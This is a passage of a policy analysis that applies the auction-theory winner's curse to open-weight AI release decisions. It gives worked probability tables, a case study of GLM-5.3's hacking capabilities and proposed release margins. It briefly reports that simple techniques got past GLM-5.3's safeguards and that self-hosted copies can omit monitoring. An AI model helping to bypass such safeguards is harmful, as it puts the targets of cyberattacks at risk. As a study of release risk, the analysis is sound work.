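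Open weights make the problem harder, since someone else may have modified the model before it caused harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that contracts can divide the risk between the original developer and a company that adapts its model. An anonymous attacker, however, will not honour such a contract. Liability is also weakest for the worst disasters, because a developer cannot pay for more harm than its money or insurance can cover. If a company worth 5 publishes a model that does harm of 36, it loses at most 5.

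Liability can also deter good releases, because it usually makes developers pay for harm without rewarding them for benefit. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 30 and a harm of 20, so V is +10. If the developer earns 10 of the benefit and pays for all of the harm, it loses 10 by publishing and will hold back. This risk is greater for open models, because their benefits go largely to people who never pay the developer.

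Rules can also increase a developer's private gain from releasing a model openly. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, and Qiu and colleagues show how such an exemption can lead a developer to open its model just enough to qualify.

Better information alone would not solve this problem. If the four developers in the last table pooled their evidence and learned that V was −1, all of them would still publish, because they accept any V above −2. If liability made them count all of V, they would accept only a V above −0.5, so they would not publish on the same evidence.

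## Whether developers face the same downside and err independently

Private gain or its own values can lead a developer to publish a model even if it judges the harm correctly. Developers that agree about everything a model would do may still disagree about publishing it, because they value openness, security or their own country's position differently. The auction analogy leaves out these differences because it treats V as one quantity that every developer is trying to estimate. The calculations so far also assume that developers' errors are independent, although developers often rely on the same tests.

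### Facts and values

In the original example, the true harm was 36 and four developers estimated it at 27, 33, 38 and 44, so only the first expected a gain from publishing. Suppose instead that all four know the harm is 36 but weigh it differently against the benefit of 30. If their weights are 0.75, 0.92, 1.06 and 1.22, they again value publishing at about +3, −3, −8 and −14. The first developer still publishes, and someone who sees only the decisions can't tell whether the developers disagree about the size of the harm or about how much weight to give it.

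If the four developers disagree about the size of the harm, the other three's refusal to release is evidence that the first has underestimated it. If they disagree only about how heavily to weigh the harm, the refusal gives the first developer no new information, so it has no error to correct by shading its estimate. The release still affects the other three, who oppose it and may reasonably want a say. But that dispute is about who should decide, and more evidence about the model won't settle it.

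National advantage can divide developers even more sharply. Suppose a developer's own country would get two thirds of the benefit and bear one third of the harm. If the developer counts only its own country, it expects 20 − 12 = +8, while a developer that counts only the rest of the world expects 10 − 24 = −14. Neither developer has made a mistake about the facts, and their two figures add up to the true V of −6.

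In Milgrom and Weber's general auction model, which covers such mixtures, how much a bidder values the item can depend partly on its own taste and partly on facts that matter to all the bidders. The winner's curse applies only to estimates of those facts. Differences in developers' values therefore weaken the curse, just as differences in private stakes do, because the developer keenest to release may be driven by its values and have an ordinary estimate of the harm.

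One way to tell errors from differences in values is to ask whether evidence could, in principle, settle the disagreement. It could if developers disagree about how much more often an unskilled attacker would succeed with the model, though the answer may be hard to find. But they may also disagree about how much extra crime a society should accept so that small firms don't depend on a few suppliers, which is a question of values. Someone who believes moral questions have right answers could call some of these differences errors too, but no test of the model would show who was wrong.

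Public arguments about open weights tend to mix forecasts with values. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, argued in August 2026 that a world with open attack surfaces also needs an "open shield", as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. This argument combines a forecast that wide access will help defenders more than attackers with a view about who deserves defensive tools. Only the forecast can turn out to be false, but values can still cause factual errors if a company that prizes openness accepts reassuring test results too readily.

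### When developers make the same mistakes

We can split each developer's error into a part that all developers share and a private part. For developer *i*, the error is

eᵢ = √r × S + √(1 − r) × Pᵢ

Here S is the shared part and Pᵢ is the private part, which is independent for each developer. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each developer is as accurate as in the running example. The number r is the correlation between any two developers' errors. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical.

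The shared part raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, so it has no effect on which developer is the most optimistic. Selection works only on the private parts. The highest of ten independent estimates is too high by 1.54 on average, and correlation reduces this to 1.54 × √(1 − r). Averaging, on the other hand, cancels only the private parts. The typical error of an average of ten estimates is √(r + (1 − r)/10), which gives:

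| Correlation r | Average excess of the highest of ten estimates | Typical error after averaging all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Correlation therefore weakens both the curse and the gain from pooling. At r = 0.5, ten estimates contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand contain less than two would. At r = 0.9, ten estimates contain little more information than one.

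With four naive developers, the running example changes as follows:

| Correlation r | Release when V = −1 | Release when V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 91% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The last row is the same as for a single developer. Mistaken releases become rarer as r rises, but the developers are more likely to make them together. When V is −1, the chance that all four want to publish is below 0.1% with independent errors, about 2% at r = 0.5 and about 9% at r = 0.9. In those cases, a vote would approve the release.

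Careful developers should also correct less for the winner's curse when errors are correlated. If V is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the best threshold for four developers falls from 1 with independent errors to about 0.7 at r = 0.5. Rivals that hold back may all have made the same pessimistic mistake, so their caution is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Where shared errors come from

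Common benchmarks are a likely source of shared errors. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*, published on Hugging Face, reports scores for eight models from six companies on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about finding software flaws. All eight scored between 77% and 85%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the scores ranged from 24% to 78%. Developers that relied on CyberGym would all have missed this large difference and concluded that the leading open and closed models were about equally dangerous.

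Developers may share tools as well as tests. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian technology company noze, points out that Z.ai ran its model inside Claude Code, a programming tool made by its competitor Anthropic. If such a tool prevents models from showing some ability, everyone who uses it will underestimate that ability.

Weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do, has a similar effect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

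Testers can miss a skill that a model has more easily than they can credit it with one it lacks, so this kind of error probably makes models look safer than they are. The assumption that S averages zero would then be too optimistic. If every developer underestimates the harm by the same amount, averaging their estimates won't remove the error, and a margin based only on how much they disagree will be too small.

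Shared tests can also exaggerate a model's skill. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers had told it not to, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model that remembers answers can score well on a public benchmark without doing as well on new problems, and every developer that trusts the benchmark will make the same error.

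Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could add to the correlation. Two models that learned from the same stronger model may refuse the same questions, causing testers to miss the same skills in both. It is unclear how much this affects estimates of harm, and developers rarely publish numerical estimates from which anyone could calculate r.

Comparisons by outside evaluators give a rough idea of both parts of the error. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Britain's AISI found the same on its short tasks, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the two institutes also test models together. For the later GLM-5.3, CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, while Barry estimated six to seven. Evaluators can therefore disagree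 by two or three months about one model, although part of that gap may come from their using different tests.

Under the taxonomy cited above, developers would specify the attacker they have in mind before they test, using six attributes that include technical skill, money and time. Developers currently leave many of these assumptions unstated, so two developers may reach different estimates because one imagined a lone amateur and the other a well-funded group. Common definitions would make results easier to compare and remove some private error. But if every developer used the same attacker profile and it omitted an important kind of attacker, their shared error would grow. Developers could reduce that risk by defining the attributes in the same way but testing against different attackers.

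### The release of GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 comes close to the situation in the winner's curse model, because several companies were approaching a similar capability and made different choices. The sequence began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from commercial release. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead started Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive use.

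Anthropic's reason was the model's sudden improvement at writing working attacks. Anthropic had reported that its previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into such attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later explained in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company expected other models to reach this level and wanted to give defenders a head start. Defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

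Anthropic keeps all its Claude weights private, so withholding these weights is weak evidence of its estimate of V. Its decision not to sell general access is better evidence of concern, because the company gave up revenue, at least for a time.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would hold back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen safeguards, and would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of the safety consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying weights. Wagner is not fully independent, because Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote a risk framework together.

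Z.ai did not play down GLM-5.3's capabilities. It reported that the model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%). On ExploitGym, another benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 attack-development tasks within a two-hour limit and 130 within six hours, compared with 181 and 247 for Mythos 5. But noze notes that Z.ai adjusted the two-hour limit for each model's speed. Z.ai also ran only the three Chinese models itself, so the figures for American models came from elsewhere.

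Z.ai also admits in the model card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". So it had underestimated the effect of its own training, though it discovered this before publishing the weights.

Z.ai had commercial reasons to attract attention. Its shares rose by more than 2,000% between their listing in January and late June, as interest in its previous model grew, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. They fell by 3.6% on the day of the new announcement. Its competitors had interests too. On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts his warning with the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in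 July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, so Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence that Brockman was wrong about GLM-5.3.

Z.ai published the weights in late August. The date was 25 August according to noze, but AsiaOne describes a two-week delay, which would put it closer to the 28th. The licence requires very large companies to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model, but lets almost everyone else use and modify it. By 2 September users had downloaded the full model more than 94,000 times and made smaller versions that run on cheaper hardware. Z.ai had acknowledged in August that it could not control what people would do with the weights.

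In its assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI does not sell models, but it belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. They judged that the release had significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but accepted that defenders could also benefit. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it gains if customers and governments regard open ones as dangerous. Its figures showed a smaller gap between the two companies' models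 than Z.ai's had.

Later tests supported the view that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open models but still behind the best closed ones. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in simulations, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026), which agrees with Z.ai's own claim.

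Z.ai did not immediately respond when journalists asked about Irregular's findings. Its position is clearest from its statements in August, when it argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should not have to depend on a few closed providers.

The parties agreed on much of what GLM-5.3 could do, and Z.ai did not publish it because it thought the model was weak. If Z.ai underestimated the harm, it probably misjudged what would happen after release rather than what the model could do. For example, it may have misjudged how many attackers would use the model, how quickly defenders would repair their software, or how well safeguards would survive publication. A mistake about the safeguards is the most plausible, since some of them screened requests and monitored the model's work, and users who run their own copy can leave these out. But Z.ai knew it would lose control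 of the model, so it may have expected the safeguards to fail and judged the release worthwhile anyway.

That leaves at least three explanations of the decision. Z.ai may have been too optimistic about the harm, it may have valued wide access more than its critics did, or it may have published for commercial reasons. All three could be true at once. The winner's curse explains the decision only to the extent that the first is true.

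### gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can take dangerous skills seriously and still release a model's weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained copies of the model to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. An attacker with the weights could do the same, so this testing directly addresses the problem of weak elicitation.

According to the threat-actor taxonomy, the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to biological risk, and it published the model after weighing how much the model would add to what others already offered. So it could have chosen to release the model even if it expected some harm. It may have underestimated that harm, overestimated how easily attackers could use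 other models, or been right that the benefits were larger.

In the model, developers face a fixed V and choose whether to publish. In practice, a worried developer can first try to reduce the harm. Z.ai, for example, delayed GLM-5.3 partly to strengthen its safeguards. This helps if the measures still work after publication, but it also gives the developer another chance to make a mistake, because the developer has to judge how much harm remains and how easily someone could undo the changes.

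The effect of a release also depends on what else is available. Several open models already had similar biological knowledge when gpt-oss was released, whereas Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for hacking when it came out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later. If Moonshot would have published them even without Z.ai's release, and if its model was at least as useful to attackers, Z.ai made the capability available about ten weeks earlier. But GLM-5.3's release may have made Moonshot more willing to publish, in which case Z.ai's decision had a longer effect.

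This evidence cannot establish how often the winner's curse occurs. In all three cases a developer published, so the sample leaves out capabilities that every developer held back. All three models have test scores, but these are not estimates of total harm that could later be compared with the actual harm. Three releases would also be too few to measure a tendency, even if the harm were easy to observe.

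### A test that would separate error from incentive

Estimates that developers record before they decide would be better evidence. When several companies reach a capability, each would write down how much harm it expects from making the capability public, which attackers it has in mind, and what it stands to gain commercially. Each would separately state how much harm it would accept for a given benefit. Independent reviewers would later combine the companies' evidence into a pooled estimate and compare it with the original ones.

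The date of the record matters because a company that has already published has a reason to remember its estimate as low. The threat-actor taxonomy makes a similar comparison with medical trials, where researchers state their planned analysis before they see the results. Developers that hold back would also have to take part, so that the publishers' estimates could be compared with theirs.

The competing explanations predict different results:

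| Explanation of releases | Publisher's recorded estimate of harm, compared with the pooled one | Other evidence in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Lower on average | Developers that held back estimated the harm too high on average |
| Private gain | About the same | Publishers had more to gain than the others |
| Different values | About the same | Publishers were willing to accept more harm for the same benefit |
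| Shared optimism | About the same | The pooled estimate itself later proves too low |

In the simplest version of the test, suppose there are four developers with errors correlated at 0.5. If the most optimistic developer always publishes, the expected gap between its estimate of V and the group's average is 0.73. If private gain alone decides who publishes, and is unrelated to the errors, the expected gap is zero, though chance would typically move it by about 0.6 in a single case. Half a dozen capabilities would then usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart. A test on real releases would need more, because both causes probably operate together and nobody knows the size of the errors in advance.

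A company that expects to profit may also persuade itself that the harm is small. Its incentives would then make its recorded estimate too low, as the winner's curse would, but the two causes should produce different errors across all the capabilities it judges, including those it decides not to publish. A developer affected only by selection should be accurate on average across that whole set, like an oil company whose experts value leases without bias. A developer misled by its own interests would underestimate the harm across the set, at least wherever it had something to gain.

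Shared error is harder to detect. If every developer and reviewer relies on the same misleading benchmark, their pooled estimate will contain the same error. Reviewers could reduce the problem by adding other kinds of evidence, such as records of real attacks or tests by people who had never used the benchmark. But attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and if every developer withholds a capability, there is no record of the harm it would have done.

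## Whether bid shading can work as a release norm

A developer can shade its estimate of V without sharing its test results or getting anyone's agreement, so bid shading is the easier of the two auction remedies to start. Most evidence on whether people would shade enough comes from auctions. Beginners barely shade, experienced bidders shade too little, and large oil companies have come close to the right amount.

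### What bidders do in experiments

In the coin-jar experiment in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had 419 business students bid on four jars each. They told each student how many people were bidding, from 4 to 26, and asked for a best estimate of each jar's value and a range that the student was 90% sure contained it. A careful bidder would bid less when the range was wide or there were many rivals. But a range one dollar wider lowered a student's bid by only three cents, and the number of bidders had no significant effect.

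Bazerman and Samuelson also estimated the adjustment that would have stopped winning bids from rising with uncertainty and competition. Each bidder would have had to bid $3.61 less for each extra dollar in the average range, and 18 cents less for each extra bidder. These figures are rough because a few extremely high bids strongly affected them.

The students saw no results until the experiment was over, so they had no chance to learn. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied people who had taken part in at least one earlier session. Each bidder received a private estimate that could miss the true value by up to a known amount. After every auction, the bidders saw all the bids and estimates, the true value and the winner's profit. In groups of three or four, winners made an average of $4.32 per auction, compared with $7.48 if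 everyone had bid correctly. In groups of six or seven, the same people bid higher when they should have bid lower, and winners lost an average of $0.54 per auction when they could have made $4.82.

Beginners did worse. In their first nine auctions they lost $2.57 on average, and 40% went bankrupt. Kagel and Levin add that professional bidders from the construction industry made the same mistake in the laboratory.

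Juries that need a unanimous vote to convict are a closer parallel to model releases, because one juror can decide the outcome. A juror who sees evidence of innocence but votes to convict is like a careful developer that gets a good test result but holds back. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports an experiment in which groups of three or six people voted under either a majority or a unanimity rule, some after talking first. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what the theory predicts, so in at least some settings people can allow for the fact that their own vote may decide the outcome.

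### What oil companies did

Companies with experts and money at stake might do better than students. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) compared bids on 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana, sold between 1954 and 1970, with what the tracts produced up to 1991. It focused on the 12 companies and consortia that bid most often.

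To measure the winner's curse, they compared the average value of all tracts on which companies bid a given amount with the average value of the tracts won at that amount. In 1982 dollars, the gap averaged $2.73 million on tracts with up to six potential bidders and $6.13 million on tracts with seven or more. Average profits were about the same on both, although companies that ignored the curse should have earned much less on the crowded tracts. On those tracts, companies typically bid about a third of the average value of the tracts won at that amount. The data were clearly inconsistent with a model in which companies ignored what winning revealed.

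On the less crowded tracts, however, companies that bid high appeared to have overestimated the value. Texaco's bids exceeded the average value of the tracts it bid on, even before adjusting for the winner's curse. The earlier study of the same sales found that many frequent bidders would have earned more by scaling down their bids. These results are compatible with the finding that bidders allowed for the curse, because a company can do so and still bid somewhat too much.

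### Partial correction

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who correct for the winner's curse, but not fully. In a cursed equilibrium, each person correctly predicts how often others will act but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ measures this mistake, from 0 for a fully rational person to 1 for someone who learns nothing from what others do.

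Their example is a used car on offer for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a worthless car would accept $1,000, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer infers nothing about the car from the seller's willingness to sell, and values it at the average of $1,500. A buyer with partial cursedness χ values it at $1,500 × χ, and buys if χ is above two thirds.

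Eyster and Rabin found that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the experiments they analysed better than full rationality did, except in one condition of one experiment. The jury results supported their model only in the larger groups.

Applied to releases, a developer with a given χ publishes if

χ × E[V | own estimate] + (1 − χ) × E[V | own estimate, all others hold back] > 0

The first term is the naive view and the second is the careful one. In the running example, with V equally likely to be −1 or +1, this gives:

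| χ | Threshold, four developers | Mistaken release, four developers | Mistaken release, fifteen developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 22% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 | 49.9% | 93% |

Half a correction brings most of the benefit of a full one. Four developers with a χ of 0.5 gain about 0.40 per capability, compared with 0.42 for fully careful ones and 0.25 for naive ones. But in this example, behaviour changes sharply just above 0.5. A developer with a χ of 0.6 will publish at any estimate above about 0.8, however many rivals hold back. At an estimate of 0.8, V averages about +0.67 before considering rivals. Even if the developer took its rivals' restraint as proof that V was −1, the weighted average would be 0.6 × 0.67 − 0.4 × 1, or about zero. Adding developers then adds chances of a mistake without making any of them more cautious.

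People may correct better for what they see than for what they have to imagine. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) models players who neglect the information in hypothetical events but draw the right conclusions from events they observe, a pattern that matches experiments on hypothetical thinking. Auctions with rising prices, where bidders watch each other drop out, give some support to this, since beginners still lost money in them but usually less than with sealed bids. A developer may likewise take more notice of a rival's announcement that it is withholding a comparable model than of guidance in a policy document to imagine that rivals have held back.

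### Why developers may not learn it

Bidders in Kagel and Levin's auctions had unusually good conditions for learning. They bid repeatedly, saw the true value within minutes and paid for their own mistakes. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that average profits turned positive as bidders gained experience and the worst overbidders went bankrupt, so learning explains only part of the improvement. Even then, profits stayed far below the level that correct bidding would have produced.

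Of these conditions, only repetition clearly holds for open-weight releases. Developers publish new models every few months, but they rarely see each other's estimates of harm and never see the true V. A mistake is also unlikely to bankrupt them, since other people bear most of the harm.

The laboratory bidders also failed to apply what they had learned in small groups to larger ones. Developers that formed their habits when few companies could publish a strong model might make the same mistake as the field grows.

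Kagel and Levin also expected oil companies to learn more slowly than their experimental subjects, partly because staff often change jobs before anyone knows whether a bid was profitable. They repeat a story from a geologist at a major oil company. When the bidding department cut its bids so far that the company won few tracts, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill. This is only an anecdote, but the same could easily happen at an AI company if the team that wants to publish a model also estimates its harm.

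### A written margin

If developers won't learn to shade from experience, they could adopt a written rule. Thaler gave Michigan Public (2025) a test for bidders: "if I win the auction, will I be happy?" A developer considering a release would ask whether it would still be glad to have published if every other developer able to publish had decided not to.

A more exact version has four steps:

1. Estimate V and give a 90% range for it, before anyone works out the margin.
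2. Count the developers that could publish a comparable capability, including your own company.
3. Multiply the typical error by a factor that depends on that number, and subtract the result from the estimate.
4. Publish only if the remainder is positive, and record the figures and the reasons for them.

The factor can come from the formula for bell-shaped errors in Arbuzov, which gives the average overestimate of the most optimistic of several judges:

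| Developers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.74 |

The average overestimate and the best threshold are different quantities, but they are nearly equal in the running example. The best thresholds are 0.54 for two developers, 1 for four and 1.76 for fifteen. The factors assume that errors are independent and that good and bad capabilities are about equally common, so developers that rely on the same tests would need to adjust them.

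Suppose a company has a model that is slightly better at exploiting software flaws than any open model. The company estimates the benefit of publishing at 30 and the harm at 20, so V is +10, with a 90% range from 0 to +20. On a bell curve, a 90% range is about 3.3 typical errors wide, so the typical error is about 6. The company counts three rivals with comparable models, so the margin is 6 × 1.03 = 6.2. Subtracting the margin from V leaves +3.8, so the company publishes.

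Now suppose a reviewer raises the typical error to 10 because outside testers have twice found the company's earlier estimates to be badly wrong. The margin becomes 10.3 and the remainder −0.3, so the company does not publish. If another month of testing reduces the typical error to 7 and leaves the estimate unchanged, the margin falls to 7.2 and the company can publish. A developer following the rule can therefore benefit from better testing, whereas a naive developer with a favourable estimate gains nothing from reducing its uncertainty.

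The reviewer's correction matters because people tend to make their ranges too narrow. In the coin-jar auctions, the average range was about $5.80 wide and the average estimate was $5.13. A range that wide, centred on that estimate, would run from $2.23 to $8.03 and barely include the true value of $8. A developer should therefore check its ranges against its past errors where it can.

Recording the estimate first also makes it harder to do what the geologists did. If estimates of V rise soon after a company adopts the margin, a reviewer can ask what new evidence justified the change.

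### Counting the other developers

Companies cannot see every unreleased model, so the count in the second step will be a guess. Oil companies faced a milder version of this problem because their scouts could see which rivals were surveying an area, though not which tracts those rivals had rejected. Hendricks and colleagues estimated the number of potential bidders for each tract by counting the large companies that had bid on it or nearby. The median estimate was seven per tract, although tracts received fewer than four bids on average.

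A developer should also count rivals that have probably assessed the capability, even if they have published nothing. It can leave out companies that, for business reasons, would not publish regardless of what they found.

A rough count of developers is good enough in the running example. Four developers who use the margin for eight lose about 0.04 per capability compared with the best threshold, and eight who use the margin for four lose about the same. But overcounting raises missed releases from 6% to 19%, while undercounting raises mistaken releases from 6% to 17%. If the worst possible harm is much larger than the benefit, it is better to overcount.

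Misjudging the uncertainty matters more than miscounting the developers. Doubling the typical error doubles the margin, but doubling the number of developers from four to eight raises it by only 38%. In the coin-jar auctions, too, Bazerman and Samuelson estimated that a 20% increase in uncertainty raised the average winning bid by 43%, while a 20% increase in the number of bidders raised it by 5%.

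Newcomers are a harder problem than miscounting. The favourable evidence from oil leases covers 12 large, experienced bidders. Hundreds of other companies bid only occasionally, and Hendricks and colleagues left their bids out of the tests of rationality because these companies were unlikely to be as well informed. A company releasing its first highly capable model has no record of past errors to check and may never have heard of the winner's curse, but it could at least copy a published rule.

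### When some developers ignore the rule

A norm has no force over a developer that rejects it. In the running example, suppose that some of the four developers use a threshold of 1 and the rest stay naive:

| Naive developers among the four | Mistaken release (V = −1) | Missed release (V = +1) | Average gain per capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 6.3% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.0% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.6% | 0.33 |
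| 3 | 42% | 0.2% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.25 |

One naive developer more than doubles the rate of mistaken releases, to 21%, but that is still far below 49.9%. Each developer that adopts the margin makes society better off, whatever the others do, so there is no need to wait for full agreement. But a single naive developer will publish 15.9% of these harmful capabilities even if everyone else is perfectly cautious.

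If the three careful developers know that the fourth is naive, they should use a threshold of about 1.3, because the naive developer publishes so readily that its decision not to publish is strong evidence against release. Using this threshold would lower mistaken releases only slightly, to about 19%.

Partial compliance also means that fewer good releases are missed, since the naive developer publishes most of what the others hold back. Many more are missed when everybody complies and uncertainty is large. If the errors are twice as large and all four developers double their threshold to 2, mistaken releases fall from 77% to 24%, but missed releases rise from 1% to 23%. Some of these releases would only be delayed, because better evidence would allow a smaller margin later, but others would be real losses to users who have no good alternative.

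Some developers may object that restraint lets the least careful company dominate the field. The commercial part of this objection is justified. When V is +1, a careful developer in this example publishes half the time and a naive one 84% of the time. The naive company would collect more users and outside improvements, and over several years it might come to lead the open field despite making the most mistakes.

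But careful developers don't have to stay behind for long. The margin applies to making a capability public, so once a rival has published it, a careful developer can release a comparable model and add much less harm. It loses its head start, which may be valuable. When one developer is naive and the other three are careful, the naive one takes part in about three quarters of the mistaken releases, so liability for harm would fall mainly on the company that ignored the norm.

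Calls for restraint may also be self-interested. Kagel and Levin mention that oil companies' complaints about the winner's curse could have been a way to persuade rivals to bid less. A company that sells closed models likewise benefits if its open competitors adopt large margins. Its advice may still be right, but it will be more convincing if the company publishes the margin it applies to its own releases, including new hosted models.

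### Rivals' releases in company policies

Developers have no shared rule of this kind. In a July 2025 survey, *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish the weights of advanced models. One company could freely publish, with little evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous.

Two leading companies have instead adopted policies that let them relax their standards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, on the grounds that the company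 would add little to a danger a rival had already created. Neither policy included a margin that grew with the number of developers.

These clauses are reasonable to the extent that they follow marginal risk. But a rival's hosted model does not make a capability public the way open weights do, and a release that matches one of a model's dangerous skills does not justify lower standards for the others.

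A company could also go wrong by treating a rival's release as evidence that the capability is safe. Suppose it learns only that at least one of four naive developers has published. At least one publishes in 99.9% of cases when V is +1 and in 49.9% when V is −1, so a release is only about twice as likely when V is good. If each company then relaxes its own standard, the most optimistic developer's error spreads to the rest.

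A policy designed around the winner's curse would also respond when a rival holds back. One particular naive developer's decision not to publish a capability it has evaluated favours a bad V by more than five to one. The evidence is weaker if the rival is known to be cautious or never publishes weights. Otherwise, a developer with a comparable model should demand stronger evidence before it publishes.

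## Whether pooling evidence can work as a release norm

A developer that shades its estimate has to guess what its rivals know. If developers shared what they knew before anyone published, they could replace the guess with evidence. In the original example, the four estimates of V were +3, −3, −8 and −14. They average −5.5, close to the true value of −6, so developers that acted on the average would hold back. They would also hold back if they took a vote, which would go three to one against release.

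### What pooling adds in the running example

Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error, from 1 to 0.5. When V is −1, the average is positive only if it is too high by at least two typical errors, which happens in 2.3% of cases. When V is +1, the average is positive in 97.7% of cases.

Voting uses less of the information. Suppose each developer votes for release if its own estimate is positive, and a release needs three of the four votes. When V is −1, each developer votes the wrong way 15.9% of the time, so the chance of at least three wrong votes is

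4 × 0.159³ × 0.841 + 0.159⁴ = 1.4%

When V is +1, the same rule approves 88% of releases.

| Rule | Release when V = −1 | Release when V = +1 | Average gain per capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four naive developers | 49.9% | 99.9% | 0.25 |
| One naive developer | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 |
| Four developers with a threshold of 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% | 0.42 |
| Three of four votes | 1.4% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Average of the four estimates | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.48 |

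Developers with perfect knowledge would gain 0.5. Shading closes about 70% of the gap between naive developers' gain and that figure, and averaging closes about 90%. Developers can therefore get most of the improvement without communicating, as long as all of them shade correctly.

The vote has the lowest rate of mistaken releases, but it misses one good release in eight. If a tie counted as approval, the vote would miss only 1.4% of good releases but approve 12% of bad ones. Developers that fear the worst harms would do better to average their estimates and require a small margin, releasing only when the average is above 0.1. This rule makes as few mistaken releases as the vote and still approves 96% of the good ones, because the average takes account of how favourable each estimate is.

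Bostrom and colleagues compared six rules for a group of five and found that a majority vote did almost as well as perfect knowledge would. They also suggest a version of the vote that needs no communication, in which each developer releases only if it believes most of those able to release would favour it. People often overestimate how many others share their opinion, but the rule still helps if the most optimistic developers realise that they are unusually optimistic.

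### Public information and joint bidding

Milgrom and Weber also found that a seller in an auction earns more on average by always publishing its own information about the prize, such as a geological survey. The winner profits from knowing something its rivals don't, and public information reduces that advantage, so the rivals bid closer to the winner.

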